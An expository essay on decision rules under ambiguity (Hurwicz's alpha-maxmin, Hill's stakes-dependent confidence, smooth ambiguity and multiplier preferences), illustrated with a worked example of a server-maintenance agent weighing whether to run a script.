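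The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the rule in 1951 for choices where the agent knows what each action might lead to but nothing about the probabilities. The set then contains every distribution, and the two extremes are the action's worst and best outcomes. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz also worked out, in a discussion paper that year, which rules depend only on those two outcomes. Kenneth Arrow helped tidy up the result, and the two published it as *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*. Hurwicz's rule is only one member of this class. Another could vary the weights with the gap between the best and worst outcomes, so that an agent becomes more cautious when more is at stake.

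Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004), in *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, gave the version with sets of models a foundation in preferences. They wanted to separate how much ambiguity a person perceives, which the set would represent, from how the person responds to it, which $\alpha$ would represent. This interpretation has made the rule popular in applied work, and experimenters have used it to estimate people's $\alpha$.

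### How one good possibility can make the agent reckless

Suppose the agent now has an experimental script that might repair every server in the company. The script is worth 1,000 if it works and −100 if it fails. Under the nominal model it has a 1 per cent chance of working, so its expected value is −89. If the set allows success probabilities from 0 to 0.05, even the best case is −45 and the agent refuses at any $\alpha$. If the set extends to 0.2, the best case is 120, and an agent with $\alpha = 0.3$ values the gamble at 54 and takes it. The agent therefore acts because the set is wider, which cannot happen under maxmin, where widening the set never raises an action's value.

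The problem gets worse as the promised prize grows. An agent that trusted the nominal model would need a prize of more than 9,900 to take the gamble, while the alpha-maxmin agent with $\alpha = 0.3$ and the wider set needs only about 614. Whoever writes the description of the experimental script could get this second agent to run it by exaggerating the benefits.

Alpha-maxmin ignores everything between the two extremes, including the nominal model. Ellsberg's proposal, which averages the worst case with the best estimate, works better here. With a weight of 0.3 on the worst case, the experimental script is worth about −92 and the ordinary one about +1.9, so the agent runs only the ordinary one. A 2007 model by Chateauneuf and coauthors offers a compromise by averaging an action's worst outcome, its best outcome and its expected value under a single fixed probability model. A designer who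 uses it can keep the weight on the best outcome small.

Adding some optimism does not always remove indifference either. When several actions share the same worst value, alpha-maxmin can rank them by their best values, but those can also tie if the set is very wide. Ellsberg's four bets on the three-colour urn all tied at 0 under maxmin when the agent knew nothing about the mix. Each is also worth 100 at best, so alpha-maxmin values all four at $100(1-\alpha)$. The agent is indifferent between betting on red and betting on red or yellow, although the second bet wins whenever the first does.

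### Why choices do not reveal α

Ghirardato and colleagues derived the set from what they called unambiguous preference. Roughly, someone unambiguously prefers one action to another if they still prefer it after both are mixed with any third action, in any proportion. A set of probabilities represents these preferences, in that one action is unambiguously preferred to another when it does at least as well under every model in the set. Their axioms for alpha-maxmin require the formula to use this set.

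Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011), in *The α-MEU model*, proved that if the number of possible states of the world is finite, an alpha-maxmin agent satisfies the axioms only when $\alpha$ is 0 or 1. This requirement therefore excludes the intermediate values, which were the reason for having the rule. The paper also shows by example that the axioms can hold for intermediate values when the states form a continuum, such as all the numbers between 0 and 1.

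The server example shows the problem with only two states, damage and no damage. An agent with the set [0, 0.2] and $\alpha = 0.8$ values running the script as if the damage probability were 0.16. For a bet that pays out if there is damage, the worst model is 0 and the best is 0.2, so the agent values the bet as if that probability were 0.04. A plain maxmin agent with the set [0.04, 0.16] assigns the same values. With two states, as damage becomes more likely, every action gets worse, gets better, or doesn't change, so these agents' choices would always be the same.

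This agent's choices therefore reveal the set [0.04, 0.16], not [0, 0.2]. With any intermediate $\alpha$, the agent judges each action by a weighted average of the worst and best models for that action. This average lies strictly between the endpoints of the set, so the revealed set is smaller than the one in the formula. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the same agent would make the same choices as a maxmax agent with the set [0.06, 0.14], and at $\alpha = 0.5$, the same choices as an agent that believes the damage probability is 0.1.

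*Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU* (Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq, 2021) shows that choices determine only whether $\alpha$ is above or below one half, except in the special cases of a single model or $\alpha$ exactly one half. A range of values fits the same choices equally well, each with its own set of models. Among values above one half, a lower $\alpha$ goes with a larger set, so what looks like a milder aversion to ambiguity could equally be a smaller set of plausible models.

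A designer who chooses both $\alpha$ and the set of models by hand has reason to care which pair they use, because two pairs that describe the same behaviour can lead to different choices once the agent learns something. Frick and colleagues give an example with three states. One agent has $\alpha = 3/4$ and thinks the probability of state 1 is between 1/6 and 5/6. The other has $\alpha = 1$ and a range from 1/3 to 2/3. Both treat the other two states as equally likely. The agents initially make identical choices, and both value a bet that pays 1 in state 1 at exactly 1/3. Then they learn that state 3 has not occurred, and each updates every model in its set by Bayes' rule. The first agent's range becomes 2/7 to 10/11 and the second's becomes 1/2 to 4/5. The bet is now worth about 0.44 to the first and 0.5 to the second, so if someone offers 0.47 for it, only the first agent sells.

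### Later foundations for the rule

Several economists have since rebuilt the foundations by restricting the set. As Frick and colleagues recount, Gul and Pesendorfer (2015) assumed that the agent has precise probabilities for some events and considers every model that agrees with them. Klibanoff and coauthors (2021) assumed an infinite sequence of similar trials, which each model in the set treats as independent draws from one distribution. That would suit an agent that meets many servers of the same kind. Hartmann (2021) allowed a general set, but the axioms mention a particular $\alpha$, other than one half, that somebody has to fix in advance. Frick and colleagues note that nobody yet has a general characterisation without this feature.

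Their own answer is to collect a second ranking, in addition to the choices an agent makes when it has to choose. This ranking covers only uncontroversial comparisons, on which every model in the set agrees, as in *Objective and Subjective Rationality*. The main axiom connecting the two rankings requires that if one action has at least as high a guaranteed value as another, and at least as much potential, then an agent forced to choose must prefer it or be indifferent. With this axiom and some standard ones, the two rankings determine both the set and $\alpha$.

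In the server example, the agent would consider running the script uncontroversially better than a sure loss of more than 12 and uncontroversially worse than a sure gain of more than 10, which gives the two extremes. If it is indifferent between running the script and a sure 3.4 when it has to choose, $\alpha$ must be $(10 - 3.4)/22 = 0.3$. An experimenter might find people's uncontroversial comparisons by offering them the right to change their minds later for a small fee, since nobody should pay it when the choice is obvious. This seems a good solution where the second ranking is available, but it doesn't help an observer who has only a record of past choices.

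### Reducing the rule to maxmin

Vanessa Kosoy has argued that a Hurwicz agent is in a sense already a maxmin agent with a different set. Let $a^*$ be the action that alpha-maxmin picks and $p^*$ the model in $P$ most favourable to it. Now move every model in the set part of the way towards $p^*$:

$$Q = \{\alpha p + (1-\alpha) p^* : p \in P\}.$$

Over $Q$, the lowest expected value of any action $b$ is $\alpha$ times its worst value over $P$ plus $(1-\alpha)$ times its value under $p^*$. This is at most $V_\alpha(b)$, because $b$'s value under $p^*$ can't exceed its best value over $P$. For $a^*$, the lowest expected value over $Q$ equals $V_\alpha(a^*)$, because $p^*$ is the best model for $a^*$. So $a^*$ is a maxmin choice over $Q$, and any other maxmin choice over $Q$ is also optimal under the original rule.

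For the server agent with $\alpha = 0.3$, $p^*$ is a damage probability of 0, and the set shrinks from [0, 0.2] to [0, 0.06]. The worst-case value of running the script is then 3.4, as before. The reduction doesn't save the agent any work, since it has to find $a^*$ before it can construct $Q$. The new set also depends on the payoffs and the available actions, so it no longer describes only what the agent considers plausible.

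Kosoy reaches a stronger conclusion for agents with a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Each hypothesis can be a set of models. The transformed hypothesis can be described by the original, the utility function, $\alpha$, and a short instruction for finding $a^*$ and $p^*$. If the utility function is simple, this adds little to the description's length, so the transformed prior still favours simple hypotheses, and the two rules are close to equivalent unless $\alpha$ is very small. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, each set shrinks to a single model and the agent becomes an ordinary Bayesian. The argument works less well if the utility function is complicated, because the transformed prior then favours hypotheses that would otherwise have been too complicated to get much weight.

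Choosing $\alpha$ can amount to choosing a smaller set, shifted towards models that predict better outcomes. This doesn't justify adopting Hurwicz's rule, but a designer might therefore prefer to adjust the set directly, based on the evidence and the decision at hand.

### Reliability and stakes

Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982), in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, rated each probability model by its epistemic reliability, or how well the agent's information supports it. The agent discards models below some threshold and applies maxmin to the rest. In the server example, a damage rate's reliability could be the probability it gives to the operators' record of one failure in 50 runs, divided by the probability given by the best-fitting rate, 0.02. The break-even rate of 1/11 (about 0.091) scores about 0.11. With a threshold of 0.2, the highest rate kept is 0.078, so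 the agent runs the script. With a threshold of 0.1, the highest rate kept is 0.094, so the agent refuses.

Gärdenfors and Sahlin did not provide a formal rule for matching the threshold to the decision, but the economist Brian Hill did in *Confidence and decision* (2013). He starts with a regional governor who must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. The experts disagree somewhat, but a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 seems representative, and the governor approves the factory. The project falls through, and the next proposal is to grow genetically modified maize on the site. Its pollen would reach the neighbouring fields with the same probability, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand times greater, and the governor now hesitates to rely on that estimate.

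Hill's model has two parts. The *confidence ranking* is a family of nested sets of models. A probability judgement that holds throughout a large set is one the agent holds with high confidence, while one that holds only in a small set is closer to a hunch. The *cautiousness coefficient*, $D$, is a function that assigns one of these sets to each level of stakes, and never a smaller set to higher stakes. The agent then values each action by

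$$\min_{p \in D(\sigma(a))} E_p[u(a)],$$

where $\sigma(a)$ is the stakes of the action. In the version that Hill studies in detail, the stakes depend on the worst outcome the action could have: the worse it is, the higher the stakes.

Suppose the server agent uses the set [0.01, 0.03] for the probability of damage on ordinary servers. Running the script is then worth at least 6.7, so the agent runs it. On a server where the stakes are a thousand times higher, success is worth 10,000 and damage −100,000. If the agent uses the wider set [0, 0.2] there, the worst-case value is −12,000 and it refuses. Rules with a fixed set can't produce this pattern, because multiplying every payoff by 1,000 multiplies the value of every option by 1,000 and leaves their ranking unchanged.

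| Rule | Payoffs +10 and −100 | Payoffs +10,000 and −100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin on [0.01, 0.03] | 6.7, run | 6,700, run |
| Maxmin on [0, 0.2] | −12, fallback | −12,000, fallback |
| Alpha-maxmin on [0, 0.2], α = 0.3 | 3.4, run | 3,400, run |
| Hill's rule | 6.7, run | −12,000, fallback |

Risk aversion can't explain the difference, since these payoffs are already utilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence axiom rules the pattern out. Hill replaces it with a condition that works in only one direction. Lowering the stakes, by mixing an action with a sure outcome better than its worst one, must not make the agent value the action less favourably, and raising the stakes must not make the agent value it more favourably. So someone who would rather lose 12.50 dollars for certain than risk losing 50 must also prefer a certain loss of 250 to the same risk of losing 1,000, but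 the second preference doesn't imply the first. Preferences satisfy this condition and adjusted versions of the other axioms exactly when some utility function, confidence ranking and cautiousness coefficient reproduce them.

A variant in Hill (2016), *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, works well for an agent that can ask for help. It treats a preference as indeterminate if the decision maker's confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. On the ordinary server, running the script beats the fallback under every model in [0.01, 0.03], so the agent has a settled preference. On the important server, the script beats the fallback under some models but not others, and the agent could then ask an operator instead of refusing by default.

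### Should the stakes affect what is plausible?

An obvious objection is that a server does not become more fragile because its contents are valuable. If a damage rate of 0.2 is plausible for the important server, it is just as plausible for the ordinary one. An agent that changes its models when the payoffs change seems to believe things because it hopes or fears they are true.

Hill answers that the agent's beliefs do not change. The whole ranking is the same for both servers, and the stakes determine only which judgements are secure enough to act on. People often behave this way. An investor may put money into a company because of its new vaccine and still not let a daughter take it. Similarly, statisticians can report a 90 per cent and a 99 per cent interval from the same data without contradicting themselves. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill, 2018) compares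 relying on different judgements at different stakes to choosing a hammer to suit the job.

This answers the charge of wishful thinking, but critics could still suspect that an agent with changing standards is open to exploitation. In the classic test, a bookmaker offers a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Hill shows that the agent never accepts such a series. Because the sets are nested, some model belongs to every set. The agent accepts a bet only if its expected value is non-negative under every model in the relevant set, including the shared one. The accepted bets together therefore have a non-negative expected value under the shared model, which would be impossible if they guaranteed a loss.

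Avoiding a guaranteed loss is a weak standard, though, and the agent's choices under this rule still depend on how the decisions are divided. Suppose 1,000 ordinary servers of the same type share the same unknown damage rate. If the agent judges them one at a time, each decision is low-stakes, and it runs the script on all of them. If a single command ran the script on all 1,000, the worst outcome would be a loss of 100,000, and the agent would refuse, using the set [0, 0.2]. At a damage rate of 0.2, the expected loss is 12,000 either way. A designer can remove this inconsistency by measuring the stakes over all of the agent's work, but then a busy agent will use the wide set even for small jobs.

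Measuring stakes by the worst possible outcome can also make nearly every decision high-stakes. Almost any command on a server could conceivably lead to the loss of all the company's data. If the model includes that outcome, however improbable, every action except a perfectly safe fallback counts as high-stakes, and the agent again uses one wide set. Hill chose the worst outcome for concreteness and lists alternatives, such as the probability of falling below some level of utility, calculated over the largest or smallest set in the ranking. Under such a measure, a remote disaster need not put every decision at the highest level of stakes.

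### Who sets the thresholds?

Even with an agreed measure of stakes, someone has to decide how quickly the set should widen. Suppose the set's upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03 when the possible loss is 100 to 0.2 when it is 100,000, and success is always worth a tenth of the possible loss. If the limit rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in the loss, it passes the break-even rate of 1/11 at a loss of about 1,200. If it rises linearly with the loss, it passes that rate at about 36,000. Both schedules fit Hill's axioms and agree at the two ends, but when a server worth 10,000 is at risk, an agent using the first schedule refuses to run the script and an agent using the second runs it.

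Hill accepts that the schedule is a value judgement, much like a utility function, and sees this as an advantage. Experts can supply the ranking, and whoever is responsible for the decision can choose how much confidence to demand. Two people with the same ranking can then disagree openly about caution. Under plain maxmin that disagreement is hard to identify, because a wide set may reflect weak evidence or a strong dislike of ambiguity. Hill proves that when two agents share a utility function and a ranking, one is more averse to ambiguity exactly when its cautiousness coefficient assigns a set at least as large as the other's at every level of stakes.

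In the server example, a statistician and the operator might divide the work. From one failure in 50 runs, the statistician can calculate exact one-sided upper bounds on the damage rate of 0.076 at 90 per cent confidence, 0.091 at 95 per cent and 0.126 at 99 per cent, without knowing what is on the server. The operator then decides that 90 per cent is enough for a test machine, where the script has a worst-case value of 1.7, and that the payroll server needs 99 per cent, at which the agent declines to run the script. The operator's choice is still somewhat arbitrary, but so is using 95 per cent for everything. The statistician can recalculate the bounds when new runs come in. For rankings that rest on looser expert judgement, Hill (2022) describes how beliefs should change in response to contrary evidence.

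## Smooth ambiguity and variational preferences

Under Hill's rule the set widens with the stakes, but at any given stakes it has a sharp boundary, so a damage probability just inside counts in full while one just outside is ignored. Two families of rules remove this boundary. Smooth ambiguity preferences give each model a weight, while variational preferences give each model a penalty, which can grow as the model becomes more far-fetched.

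### Putting weights on the models

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed the smooth rule. The agent gives each model $p$ a weight $\mu(p)$, with the weights adding up to 1. It works out an action's expected utility under each model, applies an increasing function $\varphi$ to each result, and takes the weighted average:

$$V(a) = \sum_p \mu(p)\, \varphi\big(E_p[u(a)]\big).$$

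If $\varphi$ is linear, the agent merges the models into one and maximises expected utility. If $\varphi$ is concave, a drop in expected utility under one model outweighs an equal rise under another, so the agent prefers actions that do about equally well whichever model is right. Risk aversion works the same way, except that its curve applies to outcomes instead of expected utilities.

Suppose the server agent puts weight 0.9 on a damage probability of 0 and weight 0.1 on a damage probability of 0.2. These average to the nominal 0.02. Running the script is worth 10 under the first model and −12 under the second, and leaving the server alone is worth 0 under both. With $\varphi(x) = -\exp(-\theta x)$, where a higher $\theta$ means more curvature, the agent runs the script as long as

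$$0.9\,e^{-10\theta} + 0.1\,e^{12\theta} < 1,$$

which holds for $\theta$ up to about 0.178.

A more cautious agent would accept a lower sure payoff instead of running the script. This payoff is close to 7.8 when $\theta$ is near 0, and falls to 4.1 at $\theta = 0.1$, −1.0 at 0.2 and −9.7 at 1. It approaches −12, the maxmin value, because at high curvature the term for the worse model dominates the other. In the working paper behind the article, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) prove in general that as curvature grows without limit, the rule turns into maxmin over the models that have positive weight.

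The main appeal of the smooth rule is that it separates what the agent believes, described by the weights, from its attitude toward ambiguity, described by $\varphi$. A maxmin set mixes the two. If two agents using the smooth rule share a utility function and weights, one is more averse to ambiguity exactly when its $\varphi$ is a concave transformation of the other's.

Klibanoff and colleagues identify both parts by considering bets on which model is right. In their example, a manager consults several experts, who each give a different probability that a venture will succeed. A bet on a model pays off if a particular expert is the best informed. They assume that people maximise expected utility over such bets, but that the utility function may differ from the one they use for lotteries with known odds. The function $\varphi$ measures the difference. It is concave when the manager dislikes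 the risk of backing the wrong expert more than an equal risk in a lottery.

The exponential form is the only curved $\varphi$ for which adding the same amount of utility to every outcome never changes a choice. With a logarithmic $\varphi$, the agent becomes less cautious as it gets better off. In one of the paper's examples, this agent chooses between a bet with a known 18 per cent chance of winning 1 and a bet whose chance is either 10 or 30 per cent, with equal weights. It prefers the known chance, but switches to the ambiguous bet if it also stands to win 100 on an unrelated event with probability one half.

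### Putting a price on the models

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, keep the minimum but add a cost:

$$V(a) = \min_p \big\{ E_p[u(a)] + c(p) \big\}.$$

The penalty $c(p)$ is never negative and is 0 for at least one model. In the adversary picture, Nature may pick any model but incurs a larger penalty for some than for others, so it picks a heavily penalised model only if that model lowers the agent's expected utility enough to offset the penalty. Maxmin is the case where $c$ is 0 for every model in the ambiguity set and infinite for every model outside it. If $c$ is 0 for a single model and infinite for the rest, the agent maximises expected utility under that model.

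The axioms relax Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence. In the version given by Strzalecki (2011) in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, if two actions are mixed with the same sure outcome in fixed proportions, the preference between the mixtures still can't depend on which sure outcome is used. But it may now reverse if the proportions change. Adding a constant to all payoffs therefore doesn't affect the agent's choice, but multiplying them by one can. Larger payoffs make the costs attached to the models relatively smaller, so the same agent can become more cautious as the stakes rise.

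The best-known special case, multiplier preferences, is older than the general theory. Hansen and Sargent set the cost of a model $p$ to $\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the nominal model and $\kappa$ is a constant. A high $\kappa$ means that the agent trusts its nominal model.

The minimum has a simple formula. Let $Z = E_{\hat p}[\exp(-u/\kappa)]$, and define a new model that shifts probability towards bad outcomes:

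$$p^*(x) = \frac{\hat p(x)\, e^{-u(x)/\kappa}}{Z}.$$

Taking logarithms and substituting into the definition of KL divergence gives, for every model $p$,

$$E_p[u] + \kappa\, \mathrm{KL}(p, \hat p) = -\kappa \ln Z + \kappa\, \mathrm{KL}(p, p^*).$$

The last term is never negative and equals 0 only when $p = p^*$. So Nature picks $p^*$, and the action's value is

$$V = -\kappa \ln E_{\hat p}\big[e^{-u/\kappa}\big].$$

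For the server agent this is $-\kappa \ln(0.98\,e^{-10/\kappa} + 0.02\,e^{100/\kappa})$, which is positive while $\kappa$ exceeds about 41.

Savage's sure-thing principle gives a reason to use the KL penalty. It says that if two actions give the same result in some event, the choice between them doesn't depend on what that result is. Strzalecki proved that, under mild technical conditions, adding this principle to the variational axioms leaves only multiplier preferences, which use the KL penalty.

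The smooth formula can also reproduce the multiplier formula. Suppose a smooth agent puts weight 0.98 on a model in which the script is certain to work and 0.02 on one in which it is certain to do damage. With $\theta = 1/\kappa$, it makes the same choices as the multiplier agent, and it stops running the script at a $\theta$ of about 0.025, compared with 0.178 in the earlier version. The average damage probability is 0.02 in both versions, but all of it is now uncertainty about models, whereas part of it was previously ordinary risk within a model, which $\varphi$ does not affect. How a designer divides the probability between risk and model uncertainty therefore changes the tolerable curvature about sevenfold.

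### A penalty instead of a radius

A penalty and a radius are two ways of limiting the same adversary. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, an online chapter based on a paper by Hansen and Sargent, writes the worst case within a radius by attaching a multiplier to the constraint. For a KL radius $\eta$,

$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(p,\hat p) \le \eta} E_p[u] = \max_{\kappa \ge 0} \Big\{ -\kappa \ln E_{\hat p}\big[e^{-u/\kappa}\big] - \kappa\eta \Big\}.$$

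So for a given action, each radius below the one at which the worst outcome becomes certain has a matching $\kappa$ at which both agents have the same worst-case model. The table gives the matches for running the script.

| $\kappa$ | Damage probability in the worst-case model | Matching KL radius (nats) | Maxmin value at that radius | Multiplier value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.058 | 0.024 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
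| 69.2 | 0.091 | 0.069 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 0.156 | 0.193 | −7.1 | 2.6 |
| 40.7 | 0.233 | 0.385 | −15.7 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.444 | 1.061 | −38.8 | −7.0 |

The multiplier value always exceeds the maxmin value by $\kappa$ times the radius, because it includes the penalty on Nature. Between 41 and 69, the multiplier agent runs the script while the maxmin agent with the matching radius refuses. A designer could choose the two parameters so that both agents act alike in one problem, but the parameter values needed for this would change with the payoffs and the available actions.

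So the designer still has to choose the size of the penalty. *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016), a set of lecture slides by Hansen and Sargent, lists the radius and the penalty as alternative free parameters. A radius gives the same set of models for every plan, while a penalty lets Nature move further from the baseline model when doing so does more harm. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent (2010) recommend using detection-error probabilities to guide either choice.

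### What the agent gains

When models are penalized for their distance from the nominal model, a far-fetched model no longer has to count fully or not at all. With $\kappa = 50$, the model in which damage is certain lies 3.9 nats from the nominal model, so its penalty is 196 and its score is $-100 + 196 = 96$, far too high to be the minimum. The model with a damage probability of 0.2 scores 2.9, close to the minimum of 2.6, so it matters a good deal. A maxmin agent that included the certain-damage model in its set would value the script at −100.

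This depends on the shape of the penalty. If the penalty were proportional to total variation, the worst-case model in the server example would be certain damage when the penalty was below 110 per unit of probability, and the nominal model when it was higher. With KL divergence, the penalty rises faster the further a model is from the nominal one, which is why the worst-case model in the table moves gradually.

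The other gain is that smooth and multiplier agents can benefit from partial action, which never helps the maxmin agent with the set [0, 0.2]. If the nominal model favours acting, a small enough exposure is always worth taking for these agents, because the curve is nearly straight over a short range. A multiplier agent that can randomise runs the script with probability $\kappa/69.2$ when $\kappa$ is below 69.2. The smooth agent with $\theta = 0.2$ runs it with probability 0.46, though it would not run it if the choice were all-or-nothing. For the same reason, such agents have no range of prices at which they stay out of a market. This is an advantage for a designer worried about paralysis, but Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, counts it against the smooth model as a description of investors, because the kink in maxmin helps to explain some puzzling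 market behaviour.

Both rules work poorly for remote catastrophes, at least in exponential form. Suppose the script also has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all the company's data, an outcome worth −10,000. This lowers the expected value under the nominal model by only about 0.01. But with $\kappa = 100$ the formula multiplies that chance by $e^{100}$, and the script's value falls from 6.1 to about −8,600. The agent would refuse to run the script unless the chance were below roughly $2 \times 10^{-45}$. Grading caution by the distance between models helps when the harm is moderate and the models are implausible, but when the possible harm is enormous, an exponential penalty causes much the same inaction as a very wide set.

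### Where do the weights come from?

An agent may have no basis for the weights that the smooth rule requires. Epstein makes this complaint in terms of parsimony, since maxmin needs only a set, while the smooth model needs a set, a distribution over it and a function $\varphi$. The weights affect the decision. At $\theta = 0.1$, the server agent stops running the script once the weight on the worse model passes 0.21, whereas an agent that averaged the two models would continue up to 0.45. Someone who can defend a weight of 0.1 but not rule out 0.25 is again uncertain about probabilities, this time those of the models themselves.

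Epstein's main argument is about that level. It uses an urn with three balls, one labelled r and the other two each labelled b or g, in unknown proportions. A ball drawn from this urn determines the contents of a second urn. If the label is r, the second urn contains one red, one blue and one green ball. If it is b, the second urn contains one red and two blue balls, and if it is g, one red and two green. People can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from the second urn or on the label drawn from the first.

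Ambiguity aversion suggests the usual Ellsberg pattern for bets on colours and for bets on labels. For labels, this means people would rather bet on r than on b, but would rather bet on "b or g" than on "r or g". Each label corresponds to one model of the second urn, and the smooth model assumes expected utility over bets on models. The first preference then implies that r has more weight than b, and the second implies the reverse. The smooth model therefore allows ambiguity aversion about colours but not about labels. Epstein argues that, if anything, it should be the other way round, since the chance of drawing a blue ball is at least 1/9, while label b might not be in the urn at all.

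Epstein also varies the experiment to challenge the separation of belief from attitude. The first urn now holds 90 balls, 30 of them labelled r. In one scenario the split of the other 60 between b and g is unknown, and in the other there are at least 20 of each. A bet on b should be worth more in the second scenario, which is less ambiguous. But by symmetry the three labels have equal weights in both scenarios, so only $\varphi$ can differ. Epstein concludes that $\varphi$ can't be a fixed trait that an economist measures with urns and then applies to financial markets.

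Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein's description is incomplete. People don't know how many balls in the first urn carry each label, so the models should be the urn's possible contents. In their version, it holds six balls, two labelled r, which leaves five possible mixes of b and g. The label drawn is then an ordinary outcome, like the colour. Across the five models, the chance of drawing label b runs from 0 to 2/3 and the chance of a blue ball from 1/9 to 5/9. A concave $\varphi$ gives the Ellsberg pattern for both bets, and more strongly for labels, as Epstein thought it should. In the second scenario, the news rules out the two most lopsided mixes, so the weights change and $\varphi$ stays the same.

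This removes the contradiction. But Epstein had already objected that if defenders can always enlarge the description, no behaviour could refute the assumption about bets on models. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that the description must include whatever information people have, so it can't be changed after the fact, and that the assumption is testable with two physical urns. That seems right for urns, but a server's designer has no such information to settle whether "this server is doomed" is a model or an outcome within one, and we saw how much depends on that choice.

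Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the smooth formula from preferences over ordinary actions, without starting from bets on models. They study the case where the agent believes that data could in principle reveal the true model. The damage rate for a type of server fits that description, since enough runs would show whether it is 0 or 0.2, but the fate of a single server does not. On this reading, the first set of weights is right, and the agent can tolerate $\theta$ up to 0.178.

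Epstein's second experiment shows a real difference between smooth and maxmin preferences. Two urns, set up by people who have never been in contact, each hold 50 balls, red and blue in unknown proportions. The agent can bet on red from one urn or let a coin decide which urn to bet on. A maxmin agent that treats the urns as unrelated is indifferent, because both urns could contain few red balls. A smooth agent prefers the coin, because both urns are less likely to have few red balls than either one alone. Epstein doubts that people would value the coin toss, while Klibanoff and colleagues find the preference intuitive.

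It makes a large difference for the server agent. Suppose two unrelated types of server each have the weights 0.9 and 0.1 from before. At $\theta = 0.2$, running the script on one of them is worth −1.0 to the agent, but tossing a coin to decide which one to run it on is worth 4.1. Under maxmin, both options are worth −12.

### Ambiguity aversion or risk aversion?

A multiplier agent has a single nominal model, and its formula looks like expected utility with a more curved utility function. In an early draft of the axioms paper, Strzalecki (2007) showed that the two are equivalent when every bet is on events without known odds. On such bets, an agent with the utility function $-\exp(-x)$ for money and complete trust in its model makes the same choices as one with the utility function $x$ and $\kappa = 1$. If an agent faces only such bets, its designer could make it more risk-averse instead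 of modeling misspecification.

The two differ once the odds are known. If the server agent learns that the damage probability is exactly 0.02, as it might for a lottery, it values the script at 7.8 whatever $\kappa$ is. Strzalecki (2011) uses this difference to measure $\kappa$ from Ellsberg's two urns. With one unit of utility per dollar, an agent with $\kappa = 100$ values a 100-dollar bet at about 38 dollars on the unknown urn and 50 on the known one. At the $\kappa$ where the server agent stops running the script, the bet on the unknown urn is worth about 25 dollars. An operator could get a $\kappa$ for the agent by stating how much the unknown-urn bet is worth to them, if attitudes to ambiguity carry over from urns to servers.

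The units of utility also have to carry over, because both parameters depend on them. If the designer counts in smaller units, so that the payoffs become 100 and −1,000, the break-even $\kappa$ rises to 407 and the break-even $\theta$ falls to 0.0178. A KL radius needs no adjustment because it doesn't depend on the units.

When the payoffs really are larger, the same dependence makes the agent more careful. With $\kappa = 100$, it runs the script on the ordinary server. On the server where all payoffs are a thousand times larger, it values the script at about −99,600, as if damage were nearly certain. Hill's agent, using the set [0, 0.2], valued it at −12,000. With a fixed $\kappa$, nobody chooses how caution rises with the stakes, and it quickly becomes extreme.

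### Doubting every model on the list

The smooth rule assumes that one of the agent's models is right, and the multiplier rule starts from a single model. Newer work allows for several models, all of which may be wrong. In *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (2020), Hansen and Sargent return to their mix of named alternatives, called structured models, and unnamed ones close to them. Their decision maker doesn't know how to weight the structured models and suspects that all of them are somewhat wrong. Hansen and Miao (2018) also address both concerns, using KL penalties, in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*.

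In the simplest version, the agent minimises over a set $Q$ of structured models at no cost and pays for departures from the nearest one:

$$V(a) = \min_p \Big\{ E_p[u(a)] + \kappa \min_{q \in Q} \mathrm{KL}(p, q) \Big\}.$$

The server agent's structured models put the probability of damage between 0.01 and 0.03. The agent values running the script at 6.7 if it trusts these models and at 4.2 if $\kappa$ is 100. It stops running the script when $\kappa$ falls to about 53. The designer can limit $Q$ to models that someone would defend and use the penalty to account for worries that no one has specified.

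*Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* also describes a version with two penalties, one for changing the weights on the structured models and one for departing from each model. Together, the two penalties can make an agent refuse an action that it would accept under either one alone. Suppose the server agent puts weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on damage probabilities of 0 and 0.2. With only a penalty of 10 on changing the weights, which corresponds to $\theta = 0.1$, it values the script at 4.1. If it instead merges the two models into the nominal one and applies a penalty of 100 for departing from it, the value is 6.1. With both penalties, doubt about the worse model lowers that model's score from −12 to −23.7, and doubt about the weights makes that score count for more. The script's value falls to −3.4, so the agent refuses to run it. If both penalties are 100, the value is 6.1 again, because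 with equal penalties it doesn't matter whether an error lies in the weights or in the models.

More doubt doesn't always change what the agent does. In the chapter's example, a forecaster faces normally distributed noise and a squared-error loss. The robust forecast is the same as the ordinary one, but the forecaster values it less. This holds only if the penalty exceeds the variance of the noise. Otherwise, every forecast has a value of minus infinity, and the forecaster has no ground for choosing among them. A penalty can therefore lead to the same tie as a very wide set of models.

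When the agent makes many decisions, the penalty on a model depends on how the agent adds up the divergence over time. A permanent rise in the damage rate from 0.02 to 1/11 adds 0.069 nats per server. If the agent meets a new server every day forever and doesn't discount, the total is infinite, so the agent ignores the possibility of such a rise. The chapter discounts the divergence at the same rate as the payoffs, which makes the penalty finite and lets the agent take lasting changes into account.

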